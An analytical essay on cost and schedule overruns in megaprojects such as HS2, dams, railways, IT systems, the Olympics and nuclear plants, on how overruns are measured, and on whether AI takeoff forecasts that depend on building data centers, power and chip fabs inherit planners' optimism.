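# Cost and schedule overruns in megaprojects, and what they imply for forecasts of AI growth

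## Megaprojects, the planning fallacy and AI takeoff models

Large engineering projects, such as railways, dams and power plants, often cost more and take longer than planned. One recent example is High Speed Two (HS2), a railway under construction between London and Birmingham. In 2020 the UK's Department for Transport estimated that the line would cost £35 billion to £45 billion in 2019 prices and open fully between 2031 and 2036. *High Speed Two reset* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public-spending auditor, gives the May 2026 estimate as £70.9 billion to £82.2 billion in the same prices. The department now expects the full line to open between May 2040 and December 2043, according to the same report. Both estimates exclude the branches farther north, which the government cancelled in 2023. Hello Rayo's *HS2 could cost more than £100 billion* gives the original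 budget as £32.7 billion in 2011 prices, for a network that included those branches and was due to open in 2026.

In *HS2 6-monthly report to Parliament*, transport secretary Heidi Alexander (2026) said that roughly as many years of work remained as when construction started in 2020. The department also revisited its original case for the railway. According to the National Audit Office, if the department had known the present costs in 2020, it would have calculated benefits of only £0.30 to £0.40 for each pound spent, which is poor value for money on its own scale. The equivalent figure for finishing the line is now between £1.50 and £6.40, because the calculation ignores money already spent and counts the cost of abandoning the works. An initial estimate that is too low can therefore commit an owner to a project that a more accurate one might have stopped, and a few years later finishing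 the project can be better value than abandoning it.

HS2 is a megaproject. *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (Flyvbjerg, 2014) defines megaprojects as complex ventures that typically cost a billion dollars or more and take many years to develop and build. Flyvbjerg's examples include high-speed rail lines, airports, dams, offshore oil and gas fields, national IT systems and the Olympic Games. He estimated global spending on megaprojects at $6 trillion to $9 trillion a year, about 8% of global output.

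Cost overrun is actual cost divided by estimated cost, in constant prices, so 1.4 means 40% over the estimate. The usual baseline is the estimate at the final investment decision, when the owner commits to build. Constant prices exclude inflation, to which HS2 Ltd, the state company in charge of the HS2 railway, attributes 34% of the rise in its headline budget, though the auditor has not checked that figure. With inflation removed, dividing the low end of HS2's current cost range by the low end of its baseline range, and the high end by the high end, gives an overrun of about 1.8 to 2.0. This figure is provisional because the railway is unfinished and its "actual" cost is itself a forecast.

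Schedule overrun is actual duration divided by planned duration, both measured from the same starting point. From the start of work in 2020, the full line was planned to take 11 to 16 years and is now expected to take 20 to 24, a ratio of very roughly 1.5 to 1.9. The delay in years alone can mislead, because finishing three years late is a much worse miss on a four-year job than on a twenty-year one.

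### The planning fallacy

The best-known psychological account of such errors goes back to Kahneman and Tversky's *Intuitive Prediction*, a 1977 report for the US Defense Department's research agency that they published in 1979. They divided what a forecaster can know into singular information, which is the facts of the case at hand, and distributional information, which is how similar cases turned out. For a forecast of a new novel's sales, the author, style and plot are singular information, and the sales figures of other novels are distributional. They argued that people rely heavily on singular information, even when it is scanty and distributional information is available.

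Kahneman and Tversky gave the name "planning fallacy" to the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take. Scientists and writers do this despite long experience of missing their own deadlines, and an earlier study had found that engineers did the same for power station repairs. Kahneman and Tversky attributed some of the error to wishful thinking, but it often persists even when people are penalized for estimating too low. Later psychologists use the definition from Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in which a person confidently expects a project to go as planned while knowing that the vast majority of similar projects ran late.

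The mechanism they proposed is partly about probability. A building opens on time only if no supplier is late, no one strikes, the weather holds, and many other things go right. Each mishap is unlikely, so a planner who considers them one at a time sees no reason to move the date. But if there are twenty possible mishaps, each with an independent 5% chance, the chance of avoiding them all is 0.95^20, or about 36%, which leaves a 64% chance of at least one delay. People are bad at estimating this combined risk by intuition. Kahneman and Tversky wrote that adding some slack rarely fixes the plan either, because planners anchor on their first estimate and adjust it too little.

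Kahneman had run into the problem himself in the 1970s, when he assembled a team to write a textbook and curriculum on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, he recounts that after about a year of Friday meetings, when the team had a detailed outline and a couple of chapters, he asked everyone to write down privately how long a finished draft would take. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years and clustered around two. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how other teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said that about 40% of them had never finished. Of those that did, he could think of none that took less than seven years or more than ten. When Kahneman asked how their own team compared, Fox rated it slightly below average.

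The story contains two lapses. First, Fox already knew how long the other teams had taken, but his own written guess was in the same range as everybody else's. Second, after he told the team this base rate (the frequency of an outcome among similar cases), they talked for a few minutes and went on as before. The book took eight more years, about four times as long as estimated. By then the ministry had lost interest and nobody ever used the text, or hardly anybody did, according to the version in Flyvbjerg's *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006).

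The team's estimate of two years came from what Kahneman calls the inside view, which means forecasting from the details of the case, here the number of chapters still to write and the pace so far. Fox's estimate of seven to ten years came from the outside view, which starts from how a group of similar cases (the reference class) turned out and adjusts if the case has some known peculiarity. The 1979 paper made the same distinction but called the two approaches "internal" and "external". *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) already uses the term "inside view". Fox could take the outside view without a theory of what would go wrong, even though nobody on the team could have predicted the divorces, illnesses and quarrels with officials that delayed the book.

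One anecdote proves little, and Kahneman attributes the accuracy of Fox's forecast to luck, but the bias also has experimental support. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) describes a study by Buehler's group in which psychology students, late in the academic year, gave predictions meant to be realistic of when they would finish their honors theses. They took 55 days on average, 22 more than predicted, and 70% of them overshot. The students had no funding to win with a low figure, so this looks like an error of judgment. However, a thesis with one author is very different from a railway with thousands of workers and a parliament to persuade. Kahneman and Tversky also wrote that nobody had yet systematically tested their procedures for correcting the bias, and that looking at past outcomes protects against wildly unrealistic predictions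 but does not make a forecast accurate.

### What a takeoff model is

"Takeoff" is the period in which AI becomes good enough to speed up its own further development, or the growth of industry as a whole. A takeoff model is a quantitative model of how fast AI capability or output grows in that period. Authors define the start and end of takeoff differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) summarizes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition as the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson counts the years from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive work to AI that could automate all of it.

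The simplest version of Davidson's calculation divides a distance by a speed. The distance is how much more "effective compute" (the amount of calculation multiplied by the quality of the software) it takes to train the later AI than the earlier one. Davidson's best guess was 10,000 times as much, or four orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude each year, about threefold, getting from the earlier AI to the later one takes eight years. In the full model, AI takes over more of the research as it improves, which speeds up progress.

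Construction affects the speed of AI takeoff because some of the growth in effective compute has to be built. Effective compute is the product of software quality, calculations per dollar, and dollars spent, and the dollars have to buy physical things. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) defines compute as specialized chips together with the data centers and electricity that run them. The chips are made in factories called fabs, which are also large construction projects. Each of these has a lead time, the time from deciding to add capacity to having it in use. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a lead time of about two years for a major fab upgrade. For data centers that draw more than a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large power plant, its examples range from two years for the developer Crusoe's planned expansion in Abilene, Texas,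 to four or five years for Meta's Hyperion.

Those intervals are long compared with some of the takeoffs modelers discuss. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that at full speed it would take a year and a half to get from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outdoes top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which models the same stretch, installed compute doubles every six months. At that rate it would grow eightfold in eighteen months, so seven-eighths of the machines would be new by the end. With lead times of two years or more, much of the work of building and powering them would have to be under way before the takeoff begins.

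### The argument in four steps

The worry that connects HS2 with forecasts of AI growth can be set out as follows.

1. Large projects overrun systematically: the errors fall mainly on one side and do not cancel out.
2. The overruns reveal optimism in the plans.
3. AI construction (data centers, their power supply and chip factories) belongs with those projects.
4. Takeoff models rest on construction plans of this kind.

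If all four hold, the models have the same optimistic bias as the planners' forecasts, and a takeoff would probably go more slowly than they predict. Each can fail separately, and it matters which one does.

Much depends on whether planners underestimate systematically. If their errors were random, about as many projects would finish under the estimate as over it, and a forecast that adds up many projects would come out about right. Flyvbjerg argues that overruns are so much more common than underruns that the pattern deserves the name "iron law of megaprojects". That finding may depend on which projects were recorded and which estimate served as the baseline. For HS2, the baseline could be the first budget or the 2020 one, which use different prices and cover different lengths of track.

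Even a record of mostly overruns might not come from optimism, since deliberate understatement, selecting projects whose estimates happened to be too favorable, or later changes to the plan would also produce overruns. In the same unaudited breakdown, HS2 Ltd attributes 32% of its cost increase to underestimation, 23% to inefficient work and 11% to necessary works missing from the original scope. The cause matters more for takeoff models than for predicting when a railway will open. A modeler who copies a company's announced opening date also copies its errors, including any introduced to sell the project, while one who makes an independent estimate risks only honest misjudgment.

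Whether AI construction belongs in the reference class depends on how similar it is to other megaprojects. Flyvbjerg says the class should be broad enough for meaningful statistics but narrow enough that its members are truly comparable with the project in question. Epoch AI notes that builders put up the largest data centers in phases, as several buildings, so that part of the work can go on in parallel, which is some reason to treat them separately. But Kahneman and Tversky warned that knowing a case closely makes it feel unique and hides the relevance of other cases, so we would expect an AI company's planners to feel that AI is different whether or not it is. They also accepted that some questions have hardly any useful precedents, such as the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000 and the date of a cure for leukemia. A forecast of takeoff as a whole may well fall into this group,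 even if a forecast for one data center does not.

The link from plans to models could turn out to be the weakest, because a modeler doesn't have to use construction plans. Growth in computing capacity can instead be projected from a trend fitted to past years. That trend already includes those years' delays, so correcting it for overruns would count them twice. The projection could still be wrong if future sites are harder to build than past ones, but the error wouldn't come from a planner's optimism. Davidson lists among the framework's limitations that it ignores lags between developing and deploying AI, along with other delays, but omitting delays is not quite the same as relying on an optimistic plan. Software can also improve while construction is late. And research may slow proportionally less than construction does. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, four times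 the research compute only doubles the pace of progress at a given level of capability, so a shortfall in construction would cause a smaller percentage drop in the pace of research.

The probabilities of this argument's four steps multiply, as they do for the building's opening date. If each step has an 80% chance of being true and the four are independent, the whole argument has about a 41% chance. A step can also be partly true. For example, power plants might closely resemble past megaprojects while data centers do not. The data centers' better record would then be of limited help, because they can't run without electricity.

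## How an overrun is measured

Whether researchers find that large projects systematically overrun, and by how much, depends partly on how they measure overruns. A large project has several cost estimates, made years apart and sometimes in different years' prices, and the finished product often differs from the plan. Researchers must choose which estimate to use as the baseline, whether to remove inflation, whether to count changes to the plan, and which projects to include in the sample.

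The owner of a hypothetical rail tunnel estimates its cost at 1.0 billion in the feasibility study, 1.4 billion at the final investment decision and 1.6 billion when it awards the contracts, all in constant prices. It ends up paying 1.9 billion, but prices have risen 15% in the meantime, so the cost in constant prices is 1.9/1.15, or about 1.65 billion.

| Baseline (invented project) | Overrun in constant prices | Estimate compared with cash |
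|---|---|---|
| Feasibility, 1.0 billion | 65% | 90% |
| Final investment decision, 1.4 billion | 18% | 36% |
| Contract award, 1.6 billion | 3% | 19% |

The right-hand column mistakenly counts inflation as overrun. The 65%, 18% and 3% figures are all correct, but they measure different things.

### Which estimate is the baseline

*Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues, 2018) measures overrun from the budget at the decision to build, to test whether the people who approved a project were well informed about its cost. It accepts contract award as the right baseline for judging contractors. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) adds that measuring from the final investment decision avoids the bias from contractors bidding too low at tender.

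Overruns on real projects can vary with the starting estimate as much as they did for the invented tunnel. *Characteristics of Cost Overruns for Dutch Transport Infrastructure Projects* (Cantarelli, Molin and colleagues, 2012) covers 78 roads, railways, tunnels and bridges, which cost on average 16.5% more than estimated at the formal decision to build. For 37 of them, the data separate cost changes before and after construction began. Estimates rose by an average of 19.7% between the decision and the start of construction, and the final cost then came in 4.5% below the estimate at that point. Someone who measured only from the start of construction would conclude that Dutch projects finish slightly under budget. Estimates had also risen by an average of 63.4% before the formal decision. A project with average growth both before and after the decision would cost about 1.9 times its first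 estimate (1.634 × 1.165), although the average across all projects may differ from this product.

Even the estimate at the formal decision may come too late to test what decision makers knew when they committed to a project. *Lock-in and Its Influence on the Project Performance* (2013) distinguishes the formal decision from the "real" one, which is hard to date because people make it informally. Cantarelli and colleagues had to leave 24 projects out of their comparison of phases because construction began in the same year as the formal decision or earlier, which suggests that the owners had already committed. In two case studies, overruns were four to five times larger when measured from the informal decision. Two cases are too few for a general correction, but larger overruns are to be expected from an earlier baseline because early estimates are usually lower.

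The Victorian Government's *International Major Infrastructure Projects Benchmarking Review* (2021), which Boston Consulting Group prepared, uses the first public commitment as its baseline, because the public holds governments to that figure and governments rarely cancel a project afterwards. This baseline can make private projects look better than public ones, because public owners typically announce a cost early, while private owners often wait until they have signed construction contracts.

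An estimate may also include a contingency, a reserve for things that go wrong. The Dutch estimates usually included one, so those overruns are costs beyond the reserve. The UK Department for Transport's *Rail infrastructure optimism bias covering note* describes a baseline without contingency, and warns that a 20% bias on that measure does not mean planners under-forecast costs by 20%. If the invented tunnel's 1.4 billion budget had included a 0.2 billion contingency, the overrun against the remaining 1.2 billion would be 38%.

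### Inflation

Cantarelli and colleagues think average overruns differ so much between studies mainly because some studies use current prices and others use constant prices. One sound method is to put both the estimate and the final cost in constant prices. Another, which the Victorian review uses, is to compare the original cash budget with the final cash cost, assuming that the budget already allowed for inflation. The measured overrun then includes any error in predicting inflation. If the tunnel's owner had correctly allowed for 15% inflation, the cash budget at the final investment decision would have been 1.61 billion and the overrun would still be 18%. If the owner had allowed for only 5%, the budget would have been 1.47 billion and the overrun 29%.

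The measured overrun also depends on which price index is used to adjust for inflation. Cantarelli and colleagues used Dutch indices specific to construction and rail. In Australia, according to the Victorian Government's review, project costs were escalating by as much as 4% to 6% a year, while consumer prices had risen by an average of 1.92% a year over the previous decade. Over ten years, 5% annual growth adds 63% to a cost, while 1.92% adds 21%. A researcher who removed only consumer inflation would therefore report an overrun of about 35% on a project whose planners had forecast everything correctly except construction prices.

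### Changes to the plan

Walsh and Walker (2021), in *Re-Evaluating Megaproject Cost Overruns*, argue that comparing the first cost with the last is misleading when the owner has changed the product in between. The costs of three megaprojects in the Gulf had risen 17% to 113% above the contract sum, and they suggest that even a doubling need not mean the project was over budget. The evidence is thin, because only three of the six consultancies they approached took part, one of the projects was unfinished, and the consultants disguised the figures, keeping only the ratios. But the argument holds for genuine extras. If 0.1 billion of the tunnel's final cost had paid for an additional station, the overrun from the final investment decision would be 11% excluding the station.

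But many changes add work that the project needed all along. If the planners forgot a ventilation shaft, adding it does not give the owner a better tunnel than the one promised. Flyvbjerg and colleagues think most scope changes happen because planners underestimate what they will have to build and add the rest during construction. Cantarelli and colleagues also mention "salami tactics", in which promoters keep a proposal cheap by deliberately leaving out parts and adding them after approval. Deducting every change from the overrun would exclude both kinds. It would be fairer to deduct only what the owner added to the promised function, but published totals don't separate that from what the function turned out to need.

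Cuts to the plan cause the opposite error. Comparing the original budget for the whole HS2 network with the cost of the shorter line now under construction would understate the overrun.

### Which projects enter the sample

Researchers cannot draw a random sample of the world's large projects, so they use those with adequate records, which excludes many. Cantarelli and colleagues identified about 160 Dutch projects and dropped half for missing or invalid data. The Victorian review dropped 187 of 566 completed projects. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou have more than 16,000 projects in their database, of which 11,011 are comparable on cost.

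Flyvbjerg and colleagues think missing records make overruns look smaller than they are. Owners who keep good records probably manage their projects well in other respects, and managers with embarrassing overruns have a reason to withhold the figures. Those who do cooperate can often choose among several estimates and several final costs, and may pick the most flattering pair. These reasons are plausible, but nobody has measured how large the effect is. The database could also be biased in the other direction, because some of its data come from auditors' reports and auditors may prefer to investigate projects in trouble. Flyvbjerg and colleagues report that their results held across different types of source, which is some reassurance. Other researchers have deliberately chosen troubled projects. Those studying highways in Utah sought out unusually large overruns, and a study in Florida included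 only projects that had already exceeded their cost and schedule.

How researchers handle missing and extreme values can affect the measured overrun as much as who supplied the data. Flyvbjerg's group criticizes a 2016 study by the Grattan Institute, an Australian think tank. The institute assumed that the 68% of projects for which it had no early costs had no early overrun. It also removed 56 of 542 projects from a consultancy's database because their overruns were higher than any in a smaller set it had compiled by hand. In the consultancy's data, 34% of projects overran and the average overrun was 24%. In the 51 projects the institute had researched itself, 65% overran and the average was 52%.

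Cancelled projects have no final cost, so they are missing from any sample of completed ones. If an owner cancelled because costs were soaring, the sample may omit one of the worst overruns. The effect on schedules can be even larger. The seven to ten years that Kahneman's colleague gave for writing a curriculum covered only the teams that finished. The Victorian review notes that private owners can more easily cancel at a late stage, so private data probably omit more projects. A forecast of how much capacity will exist has to count a cancelled project as zero.

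Unfinished projects cause a similar problem. Only 1,504 of the roughly 5,300 projects that might have qualified for the Victorian review were complete. Recently started projects that have already finished are disproportionately the quick ones, so recent delays look shorter than they will turn out to be.

### The dispute between Flyvbjerg and Love

Academics have argued with unusual bitterness over baselines and samples. In 2002 Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl reported that 86% of the 258 transport projects they studied had cost more than estimated, and that the average overrun was 28%. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, rejected the study's methods and called its conclusions "akin to being fake news".

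They argued that measuring from the decision to build inflates overruns, and recommended measuring from the budget at contract award instead. Flyvbjerg and colleagues replied that the contracted budget comes after the decision, so measuring from it cannot show whether the decision was well informed. Both sides accept that a later baseline gives a smaller figure, but they disagree about what to measure. The earlier baseline is more useful for judging a plan before anyone has signed the main contracts.

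Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui also thought the sample too small and calculated that it should have had 383 projects. Flyvbjerg's group replied that the necessary sample size hardly depends on the size of a large population, so a poll of Iceland needs as many respondents as a poll of the United States. They added that their main results were statistically significant (p < 0.001) and that later datasets of 806 and 2,062 projects had confirmed them. This answers the complaint about size, but statistical significance only makes chance an unlikely explanation for the results. It doesn't show that well-documented projects are representative of the rest, and Flyvbjerg's group had acknowledged in the 2002 study that their sample probably was not representative.

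Critics accused Flyvbjerg and colleagues of cherry-picking. The group replied that it had included every project with valid and reliable data, and that the critics had not identified any violation of this rule. Outsiders can't easily check that claim, because owners often supply data only under non-disclosure agreements. The critics had also cited five studies of US state highways as larger and more reliable. Flyvbjerg's group objected that the average project in those studies cost roughly $1 million to $5 million, compared with $349 million in its own, and that all five studies measured overruns from contract award.

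The claim that about nine in ten projects overrun is less well supported. Flyvbjerg and colleagues defend it by citing one of Love's own studies, in which 95% of 58 Australian projects overran even when measured from contract award. But only 55% of the Dutch projects overran, although Cantarelli and colleagues followed the method of the worldwide research. In the 2026 database, Flyvbjerg and colleagues count 5,596 overruns among 11,011 projects, or about 51%. Nearly half of those projects are IT systems, so this doesn't directly test the nine-in-ten figure for transport. Even when overruns and underruns are about equally common, estimates can be too low on average because the overruns are larger. The Dutch overruns averaged 41.3%, and the underruns only 13.9%.

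A further exchange settled little of the dispute. Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019), in *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era*, wrote that the data behind the planning-fallacy explanation rest on "methodological artifacts". Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2019), in *On de-bunking “Fake News” in the post-truth era*, responded that the critics had left 13 of 14 alleged statistical errors unanswered. They also objected to a study by Ika in which supervisors rated their projects from memory on a seven-point scale. Four of the seven scores counted as success, so random answers would class 57% of projects as successful.

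### Why schedule data are scarcer

Fewer studies measure delays than costs. The Department for Transport's *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* covers schedules, but its 2004 predecessor dealt only with costs. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou also collected schedule data, but their 2026 paper reports only cost. This is probably partly because owners have to account for what they spend but not for every change of date. Measuring a schedule overrun also requires a clear start and finish, which a large project may lack because it can begin with years of preparation and open in stages.

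Promised dates are often vague as well. Where a government had named only a year, the Victorian Government's review took 30 June as the promised date. It counted a project as late only if it was more than six months behind, so a data center planned to take 18 months could take 24 and still count as on time. The review also counted a cost overrun only if it exceeded 5%, so the invented tunnel would count as on budget if measured from contract award.

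### A checklist for published overruns

- Which estimate is the baseline, and had the owner already committed to the project by then?
- Does the baseline include contingency?
- Are the estimate and the final cost in the same prices, and which index removed the inflation?
- Did the owner build what the estimate described?
- How many projects did the researchers leave out because they were cancelled, unfinished, poorly documented or extreme?
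- How far over must a project be to count as an overrun?
- Does the average cover all projects or only those that overran? In the Victorian review, the average cost overrun for transport is 28% on the first basis and 59% on the second.

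## The record for dams, rail, IT systems, the Olympics and power plants

The 2026 dataset of Flyvbjerg and colleagues allows the widest comparison between project types. It covers 11,011 projects of 23 types in 126 countries, most of them finished this century. The table below shows eleven of the types. All figures are in constant prices and measured from the final investment decision.

| Project type | Projects | Mean actual cost divided by estimate | Share more than 50% over |
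|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1.01 | 2% |
| Electricity transmission | 50 | 1.08 | 4% |
| Wind power | 84 | 1.12 | 7% |
| Roads | 2,086 | 1.15 | 10% |
| Fossil-fuel power | 136 | 1.18 | 15% |
| Rail | 372 | 1.39 | 27% |
| Buildings | 186 | 1.58 | 28% |
| IT | 5,360 | 1.73 | 18% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 300 | 1.75 | 37% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 2.20 | 55% |
| Olympic Games | 21 | 2.57 | 76% |

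Solar farms cost almost exactly what their owners expected. Only one of the 41 went more than 50% over, compared with 16 of the 21 Olympic Games. Nuclear waste storage has the highest mean in the dataset, 3.33, but that is based on only 25 projects. IT has nearly the same mean as hydroelectric dams but only half the share of projects more than 50% over, so a fairly small number of IT projects must have gone over by very large amounts.

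### Dams

*Should we build more large dams?* (Ansar, Flyvbjerg and colleagues, 2014) covers 245 dams with walls higher than 15 metres, completed in 65 countries between 1934 and 2007. Of these, 186 were for hydropower. The estimates and final costs came from documents of development banks, the World Commission on Dams and three US agencies. The costs leave out interest on debt and later environmental repairs.

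Three-quarters of the dams cost more than estimated. The mean overrun was 96% but the median was only 27%, because one dam in five cost more than twice its estimate and one in ten cost more than three times its estimate. Delays were more common than cost overruns but smaller on average. Eight in ten dams were late, with a mean schedule overrun of 44% (2.3 years) and a median of 27%, measured from the financiers' approval to full commercial operation. Planners had typically promised benefits worth 1.4 times the estimated cost. Nearly half of the dams overran their cost estimates by 40% or more, which is enough to cancel the promised gain even if the dam delivered every benefit.

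Dam engineers were furious, and several set out their objections in Water Power Magazine's *Oxford study on large dams*. Adama Nombre, president of the International Commission on Large Dams, wrote that a sample of 245 dams misrepresents the world's 50,000, and that the sources listed in the study could not produce such a high mean overrun. He and others complained that Ansar's group had not published its data. ENR's *Critics Counter Oxford Research on Viability of Large Dams* reports the same complaint from academics. Brian Sadden, a civil engineering consultant, thought that emphasizing the mean was an abuse of statistics when one unnamed dam had overrun by about 5,000%. In Good Authority's *More controversy on the economic costs of dams* (2014), he suggested that this figure might reflect a typing error in an old document, runaway inflation, or the smallest project in the sample. Flyvbjerg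 replied only that complaints should go to the journal's editor.

The number of dams is a weak objection, for the reason Flyvbjerg's group gave in the dispute over transport projects. The secrecy is a better one, since nobody outside can check the 5,000% case. But removing that dam would lower the mean by only about 20 percentage points, to roughly 76%, and would hardly change the median. Small dams with extreme percentage overruns don't explain the result either. According to Ansar and colleagues, the average dam was estimated at $700 million and cost $1,462 million, so the whole group cost about 2.1 times its combined estimates, though a few very large dams could account for much of that. Sadden is right that the mean doesn't describe a typical dam, and a country that builds only one should look at the median and at how bad the worst cases get. The mean matters more to a bank that finances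 fifty, because it has to pay for the bad cases as well.

Other researchers find smaller overruns. Jenkins, Baurzhan and Olasehinde-Williams (2018), in *Evaluation of the Economic Performance of Hydropower Developments*, studied 68 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank Group. In constant prices, the projects cost $64.4 billion, 32% more than the estimated $48.7 billion. This figure is lower because the estimates include a reserve for unforeseen quantities of work and the study excludes the cost of changes ordered later. Projects in Latin America accounted for nearly four-fifths of the excess among dams built only for power. Del ​ays were more widespread, with over 77% of the 68 projects running more than 10% late.

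The evidence on whether dam planners have improved is mixed. Ansar and colleagues at Oxford found no trend in the accuracy of cost or schedule estimates over seven decades. *Cost and schedule overruns in large hydropower dams* (Plummer Braeckman, Disselhoff and Kirchherr, 2019) compared older projects with ones started and completed since 2000. The average cost overrun fell from 46% to 33% and the average schedule overrun from 37% to 18%, but only the change in schedules was statistically significant. The newer group excludes dams that were still unfinished, which may explain some of the improvement.

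In the regression by Ansar and colleagues, dams with longer planned construction schedules had larger cost overruns, about 5% to 6% higher for each additional year. Bigger dams had longer schedules, so the effects of size and duration are hard to separate. They also found that democracies underestimated construction time for dams by more than autocracies did, although both took about the same time to build them.

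### Roads and railways

Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002) found an average cost overrun of 28% across 258 transport projects. Locatelli (2018), in *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?*, breaks down what are apparently the same projects by type. The 58 railways went over budget by 45% on average, the 33 bridges and tunnels by 34% and the 167 roads by 20%. Because roads make up almost two-thirds of the sample, the overall average understates the risk for a railway.

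The 2026 dataset has six times as many railways and twelve times as many roads, and its mean overruns are somewhat lower, at 39% for railways and 15% for roads. Railways still have larger overruns than roads, but this only partly confirms the earlier finding, since the same research group assembled both samples and the later one presumably contains many of the earlier projects.

World averages can also be a poor guide to a particular country. In the figures Locatelli compiles, railways overran by an average of 34% in Europe, 41% in North America and 65% elsewhere, though the last group has only 16 projects. In South Korea the average was 48% for rail and 11% for roads. Rail usually overruns more than roads, but in the Dutch projects studied by Cantarelli and colleagues, the averages were 11% for rail and 19% for roads. HS2's provisional overrun of 80% to 100% is far above all these averages,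 but more than a quarter of the railways in the 2026 dataset overran by at least 50%.

Plummer Braeckman and colleagues note that Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl concluded that the underestimation of transport costs had not decreased in 70 years. An overrun measures only how far the cost departed from the forecast, so engineers may still have become much better at building railways while attempting harder ones.

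### IT systems

*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) covers 5,392 projects completed between 2002 and 2014. About half came from US federal agencies, through freedom-of-information requests. The rest came from 29 companies, out of 367 approached, and some of the 29 were consultancies with many clients. Of all the projects, 4,677 had usable cost data. The sample excludes abandoned projects.

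The mean cost of the IT projects was 1.8 times the estimate, but the median was 1.0. Overruns and underruns were about equally common, which contradicts several earlier and smaller studies. The mean is high because a minority of projects had very large overruns. In the most extreme case, customizing a workflow was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000. Public projects averaged 2.1 times the estimate and private ones 1.4. As with dams and transport, the size of the overruns did not change significantly over the years covered.

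Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2011), in *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think*, reported similarly skewed results from an earlier sample of 1,471 projects. The average cost overrun was 27%, but one project in six overran its budget by 200% on average and its schedule by almost 70%. These projects contribute 33 percentage points to the average cost overrun, so the rest must have finished about 8% under budget on average. A manager who has run five or six projects without a large overrun could reasonably conclude that IT budgets are generous.

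*Overspend?* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2013), a study of public-sector IT, found that the typical project had no cost overrun, but that projects took 24% longer than planned on average. Cost overruns exceeded 25% in 18% of cases. Each additional year of duration raised the average cost risk by 4.2 percentage points, which is close to the effect of planned duration for dams.

Most of these projects are much smaller than megaprojects, with a median estimate of $0.7 million and a mean of $6.6 million in the 2022 study. Their record is good evidence about how forecasts of complicated work go wrong, but weaker evidence about how often billion-dollar construction projects go wrong.

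### The Olympic Games

Olympic organizers should be able to learn from past Games, because they stage much the same events every four years and previous hosts can tell them what went wrong. *Do projects learn across space and time?* (Ansar, Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2026) tests whether cost overruns have come down. It has reliable costs for 23 of the 34 Summer and Winter Games between 1960 and 2024, counting only sports-related spending. All 23 went over budget, by an average of 159%, or 134% without Montreal in 1976, which had the largest overrun at 720%. The median was 118%, for Sarajevo in 1984.

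Olympic overruns are measured against the estimate in the city's bid, which is made earlier than the baseline estimate for most dams or railways. This may explain part of the gap between the Olympics and other projects. The researchers also warn that two of the best results, the 2% overruns of Beijing in 2008 and PyeongChang in 2018, may reflect how the hosts reported their costs. The 115% figure for Paris in 2024 is an estimate from before the Games.

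For a while the Olympic record seemed to improve. The nine Games up to 1996 with usable data had an average cost overrun of 249%, and the eight from 1998 to 2012 averaged only 49%. Then Sochi overran by 289% and Rio by 352%, and the average for the six Games from 2014 to 2024 was 173%. These periods are easy to pick with hindsight, but they help explain why Ansar and colleagues found fluctuations and no sustained decline with any of several statistical methods. With so few Games, and no usable data for any Summer Games between 1976 and 1992, the tests could have missed a modest improvement, but they make it unlikely that hosts have solved the problem.

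One explanation is that a new local committee delivers each Games and then dissolves. The International Olympic Committee owns the brand and passes on manuals and advice, but the next host is in another country with different laws, contractors and politics, so much of what the last committee knew is lost or out of date. Transport problems have recurred, for example. Barcelona's mayor admitted to four painful days of them in 1992. Atlanta's transport broke down in 1996, when two British rowers borrowed a car to reach their event, and buses left athletes stranded in Rio in 2016. Hosts have learned smaller things from one another, such as how to empty a stadium safely or seat spectators in wheelchairs, but this has not made their budgets more reliable.

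Cost overrun is an imperfect test of learning, because if a host finds a cheaper way to build but cuts its bid at least as much, its overrun won't shrink. Still, a city deciding whether to host needs a realistic bid, which the Games have failed to produce. The financial risk seems to have deterred some cities. Eleven bid for the 2004 Summer Games, but Rome, Boston and Budapest all withdrew from later contests, citing that risk. Because the opening date is fixed, work that falls behind tends to add cost rather than delay, so the Olympics provide little evidence about schedule overruns.

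### Power plants

In the 2026 dataset, nuclear plants cost 2.20 times their estimates on average, compared with 1.18 times for fossil-fuel plants. "Power plants" is therefore too broad a category for predicting what a particular plant will cost. According to Locatelli, Sovacool and colleagues studied 401 power plants and transmission projects in 57 countries and found cost overruns in all but 39, or about 90% of them.

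Locatelli also follows several recent reactors, including two planned with the same new French design. Olkiluoto 3 in Finland began with an application to the government in 2000, and Flamanville 3 in France with a public debate in 2005. When Locatelli wrote, their owners expected to open both in 2019. Olkiluoto 3 entered regular service in 2023 and Flamanville 3 first supplied the grid at the end of 2024, so a record of their delays made in 2018 would have understated them by several years. The full timelines, of roughly 23 and 19 years, include years of politics and permits before construction, so they are not strictly schedule overruns.

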